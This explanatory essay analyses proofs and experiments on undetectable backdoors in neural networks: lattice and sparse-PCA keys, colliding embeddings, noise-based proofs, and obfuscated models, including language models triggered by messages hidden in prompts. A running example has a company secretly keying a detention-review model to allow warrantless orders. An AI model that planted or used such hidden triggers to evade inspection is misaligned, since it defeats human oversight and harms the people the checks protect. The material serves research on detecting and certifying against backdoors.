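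The main test used inputs of 64 numbers, a key covering 10 of them, 1,200 features and 6,000 training examples. The backdoored model classified 68.8 per cent of ordinary inputs correctly, compared with 68.4 per cent for a clean model. Adding the real key changed 86.9 per cent of the answers, compared with 48.9 per cent for a random fake key.

The theorem predicts that the real key should change nearly every answer. The team traced the shortfall to the accuracy of the half-integers. Its software allowed a phase error of up to 0.1, so the final sum could be off by about √1,200 × 0.1, or 3.5. Reducing the phase error to 0.001 lowers that to about 0.035. The real key then changed 99.8 or 99.9 per cent of the answers, depending on how the team drew the vectors, and the fake key still changed about half. Across ten settings, with inputs of up to 128 numbers and keys covering between 5 and 40 of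 them, the real key changed the answer at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

The team then ran six statistical tests for differences between backdoored and clean models. Two tested whether the weights followed a normal distribution, and a third tested for outliers in the spectrum of the weight matrix. The other three compared the models' scores and decisions. None of the six showed a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

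These results are weak evidence of undetectability. The team also compared two clean models and found no difference, which shows only that the tests don't raise false alarms, not that they are sensitive enough, as the team intended to show. Planting a deliberately crude backdoor and seeing whether the tests detected it would have been a better check. The tests also check for broad irregularities, and the theory already predicts that the pancake distribution has none.

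The models are also small, and the team says its results don't show that these sizes are secure. It did not implement the reduction from lattice problems or try an inspector that adapts its queries to earlier answers. Present computers can easily solve lattice problems in 40 dimensions or fewer, so a purpose-built search might well find these keys. The team expected detection to become easier as the key covered a larger share of the input, but found no such trend. The 2022 proof suggests that detection should instead become harder, since its security comes from the number of coordinates in the key. The experiments therefore confirm that the key works, but the claim that the backdoor is undetectable still depends on the proof.

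### A version for ReLU networks

Modern networks rarely use cosines. They more often use the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for a network that averages *m* features of the form ReLU(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩) and outputs "yes" if the average exceeds a threshold τ. The *g*ᵢ of a clean model are again standard normal vectors, and training determines only τ.

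The dishonest maker draws vectors whose variance is 1 in every direction except a secret one, ν, where it is 1 + θ. This direction is a unit vector with only a few nonzero coordinates. Finding it from samples is called sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). The claim that the backdoor is undetectable relies on the assumption that, for suitable parameters, no efficient algorithm can even tell whether such a direction exists.

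Support for this assumption comes from the planted clique problem. In a group of *n* people, each pair are friends with probability one half. In some groups, someone has then picked *k* people at random and made them all friends. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can recognise these groups when *k* is much smaller than √*n*. A good enough detector for the secret direction would solve this problem. Unlike the lattice assumption, this one is made directly about random instances, with no proof that ties them to the hardest cases.

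To activate the backdoor, the maker adds λν to the input, where λ sets the size of the change. If the number entering a ReLU is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average output is σ/√(2π). For an ordinary input of length 1, σ is about 1 and the average is about 0.40. With θ = 1 and λ = 2, a marked input gives the number entering the ReLU a variance of about 1 + λ²(1 + θ) = 9, so σ is about 3 and the average output rises to about 1.20, which exceeds any threshold up to 1. The backdoor can only change a "no" to a "yes", which is enough for the company in the detention case because it needs to change "block" to "allow".

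The guarantee is weaker than for the cosine network. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the distinguisher's advantage tends to zero as the network grows but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. It might shrink only as fast as 1/√*n*. This matters if one maker submits many models. If the distinguisher has an advantage of ε on each model, an inspectorate could examine roughly 1/ε² of them and become nearly certain whether the maker backdoors them all. If ε were negligible, no feasible number of models would be enough.

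Whether the key stays hidden also depends on the choice of parameters. With a million features of a million coordinates each, θ = 1, and a key spread evenly over 100 coordinates, each coordinate in the key has variance 1.01 instead of 1. The random error in measuring a variance from a million samples is about 0.0014, so the key's coordinates stand out by about seven standard deviations, and an inspector can find them by checking each coordinate separately. Hiding a key this sparse requires a smaller θ, which makes the key less effective.

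### Certifying robustness to small changes

With the cosine network, the earlier argument about certifying robustness applies to a specific training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the maker may train the final layer with a method designed to produce certifiably robust linear classifiers, and that networks with random hidden layers may resist adversarial examples better than others. Neither the training method nor the random layers stop the backdoor, because it is in the first layer and reverses all the features at once.

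Many robustness certifiers take a model and an input and return a radius within which the model's answer can't change. A sound certifier never overstates this radius. In a backdoored model, every valid input has a neighbour with the opposite answer at a distance equal to the length of the key, so a sound certifier must always return a radius smaller than that. If it often returned a larger radius for clean models, an inspector could use it to detect the backdoor. An efficient and sound certifier must therefore also return small radii for almost all clean models, even if they are robust.

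The theorem rules out certification only for radii at least as large as the key's length. In the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates and a key of length 20, an inspectorate could not certify a radius of 20, but the theorem does not rule out certifying a radius of 1.

### An outsider may do better without the key

A backdoor should give its owner a power that others lack. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this by comparing the best adversarial examples an efficient outsider can find with those the key provides. They report that the lattice backdoor fails this test, because an outsider can find better examples than the key provides. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

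A short calculation makes this plausible. Shifting an input by a vector of length *r* gives a correlation of exp(−2π²*r*²) between a random cosine feature's old and new values. This is about 0.007 for *r* = 0.5 and about 3 in a billion for *r* = 1. Adding 1 to a single number in the input therefore leaves each feature almost unrelated to its previous value, and the model's answer may be little better than chance. An outsider who can run the model can try a few such changes and keep one that gives the desired answer. The key is longer than 1 in every version of the construction, and with 100 coordinates its length is 20. The calculation isn't a proof, because training could combine the features so that the answer stays steady over larger distances.

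The results for fake keys in the 2026 implementation support the same conclusion. The fake keys succeeded about 49 per cent of the time, which the team treated as the chance level, and the comparison shows that the real key is special. But that rate also means that an outsider who tries ten random shifts has about a 99.9 per cent chance of changing the answer at least once, if the attempts are independent.

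The ReLU version has a similar weakness. An outsider who adds λ to any one coordinate raises the variance from about 1 to 1 + λ², while the key's owner raises it to 1 + λ²(1 + θ). To reach the same average, the outsider needs a change only √(1 + θ) times as large as the owner's, which is 41 per cent larger when θ = 1.

The key still has some practical value because one fixed change works on every input and the key's owner doesn't need to run the model. In the detention case, an employee of the company could mark an order from any computer, while an outsider would need a copy of the model or repeated access to it. The objection also doesn't affect the proof of undetectability.

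It does, however, weaken the consequence for robustness. If outsiders can find closer adversarial examples in clean models too, those models are not robust at the key's distance, and a certifier would be right to refuse to certify them. Undetectability is an obstacle to certification only when the clean models are robust, and models trained with random Fourier features do not seem to be.

### One marked input can reveal the key

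Anyone who has both the original and marked versions of an order can subtract one from the other to get the key, then use it to mark any other order. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that this is a drawback compared with the signature backdoor, whose marked inputs don't help anyone make new ones. The company could not sell marked orders one at a time, because its first customer could start selling them too.

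A leak would also expose the company. An inspectorate with a suspected key can compute the key's inner product with every *g*ᵢ in the model. In a clean model, the fractional parts of these products are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. If all 1,200 lie within 0.001 of one half, chance is not a credible explanation. A single pair of orders could therefore prove the existence of a backdoor that no efficient examination of the weights alone would have found.

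Using the key repeatedly may leave a pattern, even without an original to compare. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* notes that the same offset would recur across many unrelated inputs, so someone who analysed an archive of them might detect it, but the paper does not test this. A maker can reduce both risks by using the key rarely and controlling who sees the original documents, which may be enough if the maker wants only a handful of exceptions.

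### One hidden layer

Both constructions apply to networks with a single hidden layer whose weights stay random. Most modern networks only start with random weights. Training then changes every layer, which may remove a backdoor planted in the starting weights. The ReLU network is especially limited because training sets only its threshold, and Eggen and colleagues doubt that it could learn much.

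Goldwasser and colleagues describe the construction as a proof of concept, but their method is more general than the two examples. It requires a natural source of random features and a second source that is indistinguishable from the first but comes with a key. They speculate that other distributions and types of unit would also work.

Eggen and colleagues tried to extend the ReLU idea to deep image classifiers, including ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer. They strengthened a direction that the trained network already used to separate two categories, rather than a random secret direction. The backdoor had a high success rate, barely affected ordinary accuracy, and survived several standard defences. But they only conjecture that it is undetectable. Nobody has an exact description of how a trained deep network's weights are distributed, so a reduction cannot start from a known distribution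 as it does for random features.

In a preprint, Choudhary and colleagues claim a proof for pre-trained image classifiers. According to Eggen and colleagues, the proof obtains a known distribution by adding Gaussian noise to the trained weights of both the clean model and the backdoored one. It therefore compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has been made noisy on purpose, and an inspectorate that expected ordinary trained weights could reject both.

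## Deep networks and backdoors that leave no statistical trace

After Goldwasser and colleagues published their single-layer constructions, the MIT researcher Ankur Moitra told Quanta Magazine that he hoped the work would be a stepping stone to deeper models. Bogdanov and colleagues then described a backdoor for networks with many layers in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Even unlimited computing power barely helps an inspector detect this backdoor, but the network has to meet three conditions. The key also gives its owner a different kind of control, making the model treat two different inputs as almost the same rather than reversing its answer.

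### Three conditions on the network

The theorem covers networks that satisfy the following:

- The first layer multiplies the input, a list of *n* numbers, by a matrix *A* with *m* rows and *n* columns, where *m* is much smaller than *n*. The entries are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and training never changes them.
- The remaining layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink distances by much.
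- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

The first condition is fairly natural, because a random matrix of this kind compresses data while roughly preserving the distances between data points, as William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984. With *m* = 500, a typical distance is off by about 3 per cent after rescaling. The third condition is easy to meet, since image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255.

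The second condition excludes more. An ordinary ReLU turns every negative number into zero, which can shrink a distance to zero, so the network has to use a "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor (0.01 is a common default). Later layers also can't have fewer outputs than inputs, because such a layer sends some different inputs to the same output. A classifier with ten categories would usually need a layer like that. The theorem therefore suits embedding models, which turn each input into a list of numbers so that other software can compare or sort the inputs.

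### Colliding inputs and the strength of a key

Two different inputs *x* and *x′* are δ-colliding for a model *M* if

‖*M*(*x′*) − *M*(*x*)‖ ≤ δ,

where the double bars stand for ordinary length. The key is a list *z* of *n* entries, each of them +1 or −1, and its owner marks an input by adding it: *x′* = *x* + *z*. The first layer then computes *Ax* + *Az* instead of *Ax*. If *Az* is almost zero, the two results are almost equal, and the later layers can't stretch the small difference by much.

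For a matrix with the single row (1.1, 0.7, −0.3, 0.2), the key (1, −1, 1, −1) gives 1.1 − 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.1. Adding the key to the input (5, 3, 8, 2) changes all four numbers, giving the marked input (6, 2, 9, 1), but the output only drops from 5.6 to 5.5.

An outsider might find colliding inputs too, so Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of a backdoor as a ratio. The numerator is the smallest output distance that any efficient outsider can achieve when free to choose both inputs. The denominator is the largest output distance between an input and the version marked with the key. A ratio above 1 means that the key holder can always bring two outputs closer together than any efficient outsider can, a standard the lattice backdoor failed to meet.

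### The main theorem

The theorem starts from any efficient training algorithm that produces networks of this kind. A dishonest maker can change it into another efficient algorithm that also returns a key, with two guarantees:

- the total variation distance between the clean and backdoored models, with all their weights, is at most about √(*m*/*n*), up to a logarithmic factor;
- the strength of the backdoor is at least about 2^(*n*/*m*) / (√(*nm*) · β), if standard lattice problems are hard.

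β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. It is the largest factor by which they stretch any distance, divided by the smallest.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest advantage any distinguisher can have. For a single toss of a fair coin and of a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the distance is 0.1, the difference in the probability of heads. Applying the same processing to both distributions can't increase this distance. The maker tampers only with the draw of the first layer and trains the rest honestly, so the distributions of finished models are no further apart than those of the honest and backdoored first layers. The limits on the later layers are needed only for the second guarantee, which requires that any collision an outsider finds already be a collision in the first layer.

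### Why a planted key barely changes the matrix

A clean matrix already contains keys, because some of the 2ⁿ possible lists of +1s and −1s will nearly cancel every row at once by chance. Suppose a random list shrinks one row's sum to at most a fraction κ of its typical size with probability about κ. It does so for all *m* rows with probability about κᵐ, so some list should succeed as long as 2ⁿκᵐ is at least 1. This means κ can be as small as about 2^(−*n*/*m*), which is where the exponential in the theorem comes from.

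The dishonest maker picks the list *z* first and then draws a random matrix from those that *z* nearly cancels, so it knows one of the matrix's keys without having to search for it. Similarly, anyone can multiply two primes and so know the factors of a number that others can't factor.

The matrix drawn in this way isn't distributed exactly like a clean one. The procedure multiplies the probability of each matrix *A* by a factor proportional to *N*(*A*), the number of lists that nearly cancel *A* and so could serve as its key, because a matrix with twice as many keys can arise in twice as many ways. If every matrix had the same number of keys, planting one would not change the distribution. Most of the proof shows that this number varies little. Bogdanov and colleagues show that the ratio of the average of *N*² to the square of the average of *N* exceeds 1 by at most about *m*/*n*, up to a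 logarithmic factor and a term that vanishes quickly as *m* grows. Standard inequalities then give a distance of at most about √(*m*/*n*) between the planted and clean distributions.

An inspector with unlimited time could list every key in a backdoored matrix, but a clean matrix also contains many keys, and nothing distinguishes the one the maker knows. The lattice backdoor lacks this protection because clean models in that construction contain no keys.

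A simple test can still detect the remaining difference by summing the squares of all the matrix entries. In a clean matrix this sum averages *mn*. Forcing each row to cancel against *z* removes the row's randomness in one of *n* directions, which lowers the average by about *m*. The sum's standard deviation is about √(2*mn*), so the shift is about √(*m*/(2*n*)) standard deviations. With *n*/*m* = 20 this is 0.16 standard deviations, which gives an advantage of about 0.06 on one model. No other test, however slow, can do better than this one by more than a logarithmic factor and a constant.

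### Why outsiders cannot find a key

If an outsider efficiently finds two inputs with nearly equal outputs, the first layer must have brought them close together, because the later layers can't shrink distances by much. The difference between the inputs is a list of bounded whole numbers, not all zero, and multiplying the matrix by this list gives nearly zero. Earlier work showed that finding such a list for a random normal matrix is hard if Learning With Errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations with small random errors, is hard. CLWE is the continuous version of LWE.

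The outsider has a planted matrix, but the hardness result concerns clean ones. The proof connects the two cases using the Rényi divergence, a stricter measure of closeness than total variation distance. It shows that an outsider who succeeds with probability *p* on planted matrices succeeds with probability at least about *p*² on clean ones. If *p* is not negligible, neither is *p*², so the outsider would break the assumption. A small total variation distance would not be enough, because at a distance of 0.01, an outsider who succeeds once in a thousand attempts on planted matrices might never succeed on clean ones.

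Bogdanov and colleagues also ran four known search methods on planted matrices with up to 100 columns. On a scale where lower scores mean better cancellation, the planted key scored about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best results of three of the methods ranged from 0.03 to 0.13. The fourth, a standard algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, recovers a key that cancels the matrix too perfectly, but it failed on keys that scored above a certain threshold in tests with up to 50 columns. These results suggest backdoor strengths far beyond what the theorem guarantees. However, these keys cancel their matrices much better than any list would cancel a clean matrix of the same size, so an inspector with unlimited time could detect them. The team thinks efficient inspectors could not, but leaves the question open.

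### What more compression gains and costs

Both guarantees get stronger as the first layer compresses more. Ignoring logarithmic factors and constants, the distance is at most about √(1/20) = 0.22 when *n*/*m* = 20, and 0.01 when *n*/*m* = 10,000. By the certification lemma, a certifier that accepts 99 per cent of clean models must then accept at least 77 per cent of backdoored ones when the ratio is 20, and at least 98 per cent when it is 10,000.

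At a compression of 20, an inspectorate has some chance of detecting planted keys, especially if one maker submits many models. If the maker plants a key in every matrix, the average sum of squares over 360 matrices would shift by three standard errors. At a compression of 10,000, reaching the same confidence would take 180,000 matrices.

The strength guarantee also requires substantial compression. With *n* = 10,000 and *m* = 500, the formula gives a strength of about 470 before counting the later layers. A leaky ReLU with the default factor of 0.01 can shrink one distance 100 times more than another, so one such layer could reduce the guaranteed strength to about 5, and a second could reduce it below 1, making the guarantee worthless. Halving *m* to 250 raises the initial strength to about 700 million, enough for four such layers. The theorem therefore covers deep networks, but each layer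 reduces the exponential strength gained from compression.

Compression discards information. At a ratio of 10,000, the first layer turns an image of a million pixels into 100 numbers. These preserve the distance between two images to within about 7 per cent, which may be enough to tell a boot from a shirt, but a model probably could not use them to read a warrant number. The most secure version of the backdoor is therefore limited to models that can only do tasks that don't need fine detail, unless the inputs are enormous.

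### What the key would do to a detention order

This key would be less convenient for the company in the detention case than the earlier ones. If the model blocks an order without a warrant, it also blocks the marked version, because it doesn't distinguish between them. The company would have to start with an order that the model allows and use the key to change its meaning.

Adding the key to a scanned page achieves nothing, since it invisibly raises or lowers each pixel's brightness by 1 and leaves the words unchanged. But the model might instead read a form on which every entry is a whole number, including the detainee's number in the population register and a field that contains 1 if a warrant is attached and 0 if not. Adding the key to a lawful order could then replace the detainee with the next person in the register and change the warrant field to 0, while the model still responded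 as it did to the original. The company couldn't choose the changes freely, because the key alters every field at once and the result would have to pass as a genuine order.

The theorem also doesn't cover the reviewer's final answer. If a model outputs only "allow" or "block", any two allowed orders collide because they produce the same answer, so the key gives no special power to create a collision. The strength guarantee applies to the embedding from which the answer is computed, and it matters most when software compares embeddings directly, for instance to check whether a new order matches one that a judge has approved. In that case a collision is a false match, and only the key's owner can produce one that close at will.

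### Pictures of boots

To show that such networks can learn something, Bogdanov and colleagues trained one on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grey pictures of clothes in ten categories. Its frozen first layer compressed 784 pixel values into 256 numbers. A linear classifier using the network's embeddings reached about 89 per cent accuracy, compared with at most about 84 per cent for purely linear models. The team then added an enlarged version of the key to a picture of an ankle boot. This visibly altered the picture, but its embedding was much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's was. To keep the marked pictures within the permitted range of brightness, they first had to make all the pictures greyer, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5 per cent.

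The demonstration confirms that the key works, but it barely tests the theorem. The compression is only about 3, so √(*m*/*n*) is 0.57 and the formula for strength gives a value below 1, which makes both guarantees vacuous at this size. The team did not estimate the actual distance between its clean and backdoored models, and it presents the experiment only as a proof of concept.

### The same secret as proof of ownership

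A maker could also use the key honestly, to show that it trained a model that someone else claims as their own. It would publish *z*, and anyone could then check, without access to the weights, that the model gives almost equal outputs on *z* and on the all-zero list. Under the same lattice assumption, nobody else could have found such a *z* efficiently. This simple version works only once, because publishing *z* reveals the key to everyone. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the check would be reusable with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that someone holds a secret without revealing it.

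An inspectorate could not treat the watermark as harmless, because the same list of numbers is also the backdoor. A maker who proves ownership therefore proves that it can create collisions at will, and one who offers no proof may still have a key. Both uses require the maker to choose the first layer, which it cannot do if the matrix has to come from a public random seed.

### A proof for ordinary image classifiers

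Few deployed models have a frozen random first layer. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) study image classifiers that people download from public repositories such as Hugging Face, with every layer trained in the usual way. Their attack changes only the last, fully connected layers. They claim that no efficient inspector, even with all the weights, can keep its advantage in detecting the backdoor above a fixed level as those layers grow wider. The claim relies on the assumption that sparse PCA is hard, as does the 2022 ReLU backdoor.

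They tested three architectures on three image collections, running each of the nine combinations ten times. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network put marked pictures in the attacker's chosen category 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.5 per cent for ResNet-18 and 99.6 per cent for a Vision Transformer. On German traffic signs, which have 43 categories, average success rates were lower, between 61 and 75 per cent, and results varied widely from run to run. Retraining on a small clean sample left the success rate above 99 per cent in two of the CIFAR-10 cases but cut it from 80 to 3 per cent for ResNet-18 on house numbers.

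Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 in distinguishing the backdoored models from the clean comparison models. Choudhary and colleagues describe this as close to random guessing. With only ten models of each kind per combination, guessing would produce a similar figure. For example, a detector that flagged 30 per cent of all models at random would have an average advantage of about 0.16. One detector, UNICORN, may have done slightly better than chance, since it flagged 28 of the 90 backdoored models and 15 of the 90 clean ones.

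Simply checking accuracy might have detected the backdoor in ResNet-18 better than all three tests. The backdoor reduced the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.8 to 78.3 per cent, while the clean comparison models stayed at 86.8. Given how much the results varied between runs, rejecting every model below 85 per cent would probably have caught most of the backdoored ones and rejected almost none of the clean ones. The same check would have been useless against the Vision Transformer, which lost only 0.2 points. These results are consistent with the theorem, which describes what happens as layers grow without limit and gives no figure for any particular size. Choudhary and colleagues explain that they can't supply one because the planted clique conjecture behind the assumption doesn't specify a rate either. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that backdoors are undetectable in networks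 of the size they tested.

### A conjecture instead of a proof

Eggen and colleagues describe the inspector's task as deciding whether the weights come from the distribution that honest training produces or from the same distribution with one direction strengthened. The inspector has a single model and, by assumption, can't train clean ones for comparison. An unusually strong direction isn't proof of a backdoor by itself, because training creates strong directions whenever it learns a useful feature. They conjecture, without proving it, that for suitable settings no practical test can tell the two cases apart, even if the inspector knows which direction to examine.

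The conjecture is plausible for a buyer with no means of training a model, but it is much weaker than a hardness assumption. Cryptographers have tried for decades to solve lattice problems, and nobody has made a comparable effort here. Eggen and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't say how strong the change may be before it becomes detectable. The conjecture would not cover an inspectorate that could train a few dozen clean models on similar data.

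Their experiments covered everyday and medical images, with 16 pairs of source and target categories. Between 85 and 100 per cent of marked inputs reached the target category, and Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector, detected none of the backdoors. Accuracy mostly held up, although ResNet-18 fell from 93 to 84 per cent in one test on tissue images. To measure how much the backdoor contributed, the team also tried the same marked inputs on clean models. For one pair of blood-cell types, the success rate rose from 0 per cent on the clean model to 89 per cent on the backdoored one. For cars meant to be classified as trucks, it rose only from 91 to 95 per cent, so the mark was already an effective adversarial example and the backdoor added little.

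### Is a noisy model a fair stand-in for a clean one?

The proof by Choudhary and colleagues compares the backdoored model with a reference model made by adding random normal noise to some of an honest model's weights. The backdoored model receives the same noise plus a hidden component, which is hard to detect because sparse PCA is hard. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't produce such noisy models. They also object that the proof assumes ReLU units, while many modern networks use others, but this assumption matters mainly for showing that the trigger works, not that the backdoor is hidden.

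Choudhary and colleagues anticipate the objection about noise. They hold that whether a model has a backdoor depends only on the answers it gives. The noise is too small to change the original model's answers, so the noisy model is as clean as the original and a sound detector must pass it. A detector that can't tell the backdoored model from the noisy one must then pass the backdoored model too. This is true even if nobody would produce the noisy model in practice, because one kind of harmless model that the detector can't tell from harmful ones is enough to defeat it.

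One weakness of the argument is that the proof covers only inputs on which the original model prefers its answer by a sufficient margin, and it assumes that nearly all ordinary inputs are like this. In the experiments, the noisy and original models agreed on between 97.17 and 99.97 per cent of inputs. That is close on average, but a claim that a model blocks every order without a warrant also covers the inputs on which the two models disagreed. The assumption doesn't directly cover triggered inputs, which aren't ordinary, although the triggers that the team tested had almost the same effect on both models.

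The more serious difficulty is that a certifier doesn't have to be a sound detector in this sense. It may refuse harmless models as long as honest makers can still get theirs approved. If honest training never leaves this kind of noise in the weights, an inspectorate could reject every model that has it. That would be unfair to the rare maker who added noise for a good reason, but it would hardly affect honest makers in general. If the "clean" models in the certification lemma are noisy ones, and the inspectorate accepts no noisy models, then the acceptance rate *p* is 0 and the lemma gives the company no guarantee.

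The inspectorate would have to recognise the noise, and it might not be able to, because trained weights already look partly random and a small addition may not stand out. The objection also depends on what counts as normal practice. Eggen and colleagues themselves test adding noise to a model's weights as a defence against backdoors. If an agreed training procedure ended with this step, clean models would contain noise too, and the objection would no longer apply.

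A public repository accepts models that strangers have retrained, merged or compressed in ways it never prescribed, so it has no standard for deciding when a model's weights are too noisy. It can judge little except behaviour, which is the situation Choudhary and colleagues assume in their theorem. An inspectorate that prescribes the training procedure can insist on weights that look like the procedure's output, and the theorem does not show that a backdoored model would pass that check.

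## Hiding the lock by obfuscation, and the case of language models

Choudhary and colleagues obtained their proof by adding noise to the clean models. An earlier white-box result changes the clean models far more, but it covers trained networks of almost any kind, including language models. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) assume that honest makers scramble every finished model with a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) before releasing it. A dishonest maker can add a locked exception before scrambling the model, and no efficient inspector can tell whether it is there.

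### What indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees

An obfuscator takes a program and returns another that does the same thing but is meant to be hard to understand. For their proofs, cryptographers describe programs as Boolean circuits, which consist of AND, OR and NOT gates, and measure a circuit's size by its number of gates. An efficient randomised procedure iO is an indistinguishability obfuscator if it meets two conditions:

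- for every circuit *C*, the circuit iO(*C*) gives the same output as *C* on every input;
- if two circuits *C*₀ and *C*₁ have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient distinguisher has more than a negligible advantage at telling iO(*C*₀) from iO(*C*₁).

Two short programs could each perform the warrant check. The first blocks every order without a warrant. The second does the same, except that it allows a warrantless order if the square of the file number ends in 7. No whole number has a square ending in 7, so the exception never applies and the two programs always agree. If someone pads the first program with idle steps until it is as long as the second, then obfuscates one of them, nobody who receives the result can efficiently tell which program it came from, or whether the original code contained an exception.

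If the second program tests for a 6 instead of a 7, the exception applies to every file number ending in 4 or 6. The programs now behave differently, so the guarantee no longer covers them.

The definition doesn't even require the result to be hard to read. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes a known, simple method that meets every requirement except efficiency. It lists all circuits with the same size and behaviour as *C* and returns the first in alphabetical order. Two equivalent circuits of equal size therefore give the same result, so even unlimited computing power can't reveal which one was the input, though the result itself might be easy to read.

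Cryptographers settled for iO because a stronger definition is unachievable in general. Ideally, an obfuscated program would be a "virtual black box", revealing nothing that one couldn't learn by running it. Boaz Barak and co-authors proved in 2001 that no general method achieves this. But among efficient obfuscators, iO is equivalent to "best-possible" obfuscation, a result that *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) attributes to Goldwasser and Rothblum. This means that iO's output reveals no more than any other program of the same size and behaviour would.

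### Why obfuscating the signature circuit is not enough

An inspector can find the signature-circuit backdoor by reading the weights. An obvious way to hide it is to obfuscate the whole model. Goldwasser and colleagues considered this in 2022 and concluded that the guarantees of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) "are not strong enough to yield white-box undetectability". They did not elaborate, but the definitions suggest two obstacles.

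One obstacle is that the backdoored and clean models behave differently. Every message has a valid signature, even if only the key's owner can find it, so the signature circuit changes the model's output on some inputs. However rare those inputs are, the obfuscation guarantee no longer applies. The other obstacle is that the backdoored model has to look like the output of ordinary training, which is plain weights. An obfuscated model would stand out even if nobody could work out what it did.

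Kalavasis and colleagues overcome the first obstacle with a lock that may or may not have a key. They avoid the second by making obfuscation part of the honest procedure.

### The proof, step by step

In the honest procedure, the maker trains a network by any method, converts it into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest maker follows the same steps but adds an exception to the circuit just before obfuscating it.

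The conversions slightly reduce accuracy, because a circuit can take only a limited number of binary digits as input. If the network's output never changes more than *L* times as fast as its input, rounding each input number to *k* binary digits changes the output by at most *L*/2ᵏ. With *L* = 100 and *k* = 20, this limit is about 0.0001.

The lock uses a pseudorandom generator, PRG, which stretches a random seed of λ bits into a string of 2λ bits. No efficient procedure can distinguish this string from 2λ truly random bits. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. The backdoored circuit contains a fixed string *r* and applies the generator to one part of every input. If the result equals *r*, the lock opens and the exception takes effect. The dishonest maker draws a secret seed *s* and sets *r* = PRG(*s*), so *s* opens the lock.

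The proof compares obfuscated versions of three circuits, all padded to the same size:

1. the clean circuit, with no lock;
2. a circuit with a lock whose *r* is truly random;
3. the backdoored circuit, with *r* = PRG(*s*).

No maker ever builds the second circuit. It serves only to connect the other two.

The first and second circuits give the same output on every input if no seed produces the truly random string *r*. The generator has at most 2^λ possible outputs, one for each seed, but there are 2^(2λ) strings of the right length, so *r* is one of the outputs with probability at most 2^(−λ). With 10-bit seeds this is 1,024 out of 1,048,576, or about one in a thousand, and with 128-bit seeds it is negligible. If *r* is not one of the outputs, no seed opens the lock and the exception never applies, like the one for squares ending in 7, so iO hides the difference between the two circuits.

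The second and third circuits differ only in how the maker chose *r*. If an efficient distinguisher could tell their obfuscated versions apart, anyone could test whether a string was random or came from the generator by building the string into the lock, obfuscating the circuit and running the distinguisher on it. This would break the generator, so no efficient distinguisher can tell them apart.

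A distinguisher's advantage between the clean and backdoored circuits is at most the sum of its advantages in these two comparisons, and both are negligible. Converting the circuits back into networks doesn't help, because the distinguisher could have done that itself. (The printed formulas also apply the generator to *r*, but the argument works only if the lock compares its result with *r* directly.)

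A puzzle that is hard only in the worst case could not replace the generator. Kalavasis and colleagues consider a lock based on a logical formula that some input satisfies in the backdoored model and no input satisfies in the clean one. Deciding whether a formula has a solution is hard in general, but a particular formula may be easy, and an inspector might happen to know the solution to the one the maker used. The generator's locks are hard on average when the maker draws the seed at random.

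The exception also requires a valid signature on the rest of the input, which makes the backdoor non-replicable but does not help make it undetectable. The final theorem combines the lock with the signature. For any trained network with a limit *L* and any tolerance ε, the maker can choose the settings so that a marked input differs from the original by at most ε in each number and produces an output within ε of a value the maker picked in advance.

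The maker needs only the trained network to insert this backdoor, so a proof of honest training would not rule it out. The proof would also have to cover the conversion and the obfuscation.

### Hidden messages and language models

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. The seed can't go into the low-order digits of the input, as it would with an image, because text has none. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore turn to steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another. They assume a pair of functions. The first, σ, takes a prompt *x* and a secret string of bits *m* and returns an altered prompt. The second, σ⁻¹, recovers the secret string:

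σ⁻¹(σ(*x*, *m*)) = *m*

Their definition of a backdoor involves two language models, an honest one *f* and a malicious one *f̂*, and a condition *E* on the hidden message. A model that is supposed to implement *f* is backdoored if it behaves

- approximately like *f* on prompts whose hidden message does not satisfy *E*;
- approximately like *f̂* on prompts whose hidden message does.

The trigger therefore replaces the whole model instead of changing one answer. If the reviewer in the detention case were a language model that explained its decisions, the malicious model could write a plausible legal justification for detaining someone without a warrant.

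In the construction, *E* is the lock, which opens only if the hidden message is a seed that produces *r*. The proof is the same as before. If *r* is truly random, almost certainly no message opens the lock, so the malicious model never runs.

The theorem establishes that nobody can efficiently detect the malicious model inside the obfuscated one, but not that a marked order would look innocent. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a suitable σ exists and do not build one. As an illustration, they suggest letting the standard spelling of a word stand for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed would need 128 such words, about half of them misspelt, which would look strange in a one-page order. Their formal definition also doesn't require the altered prompt to resemble the original, so a function that replaced the order with the seed would satisfy it.

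The language version also omits the signature, so anyone who can decode the hidden message in one marked order can copy the seed into another. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open how to define non-replicability for text. In an earlier version of the paper, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Learning and Language Models* (2024), they acknowledge that a second language model could erase the message by correcting the misspellings, but they expect a modified backdoor could get around this.

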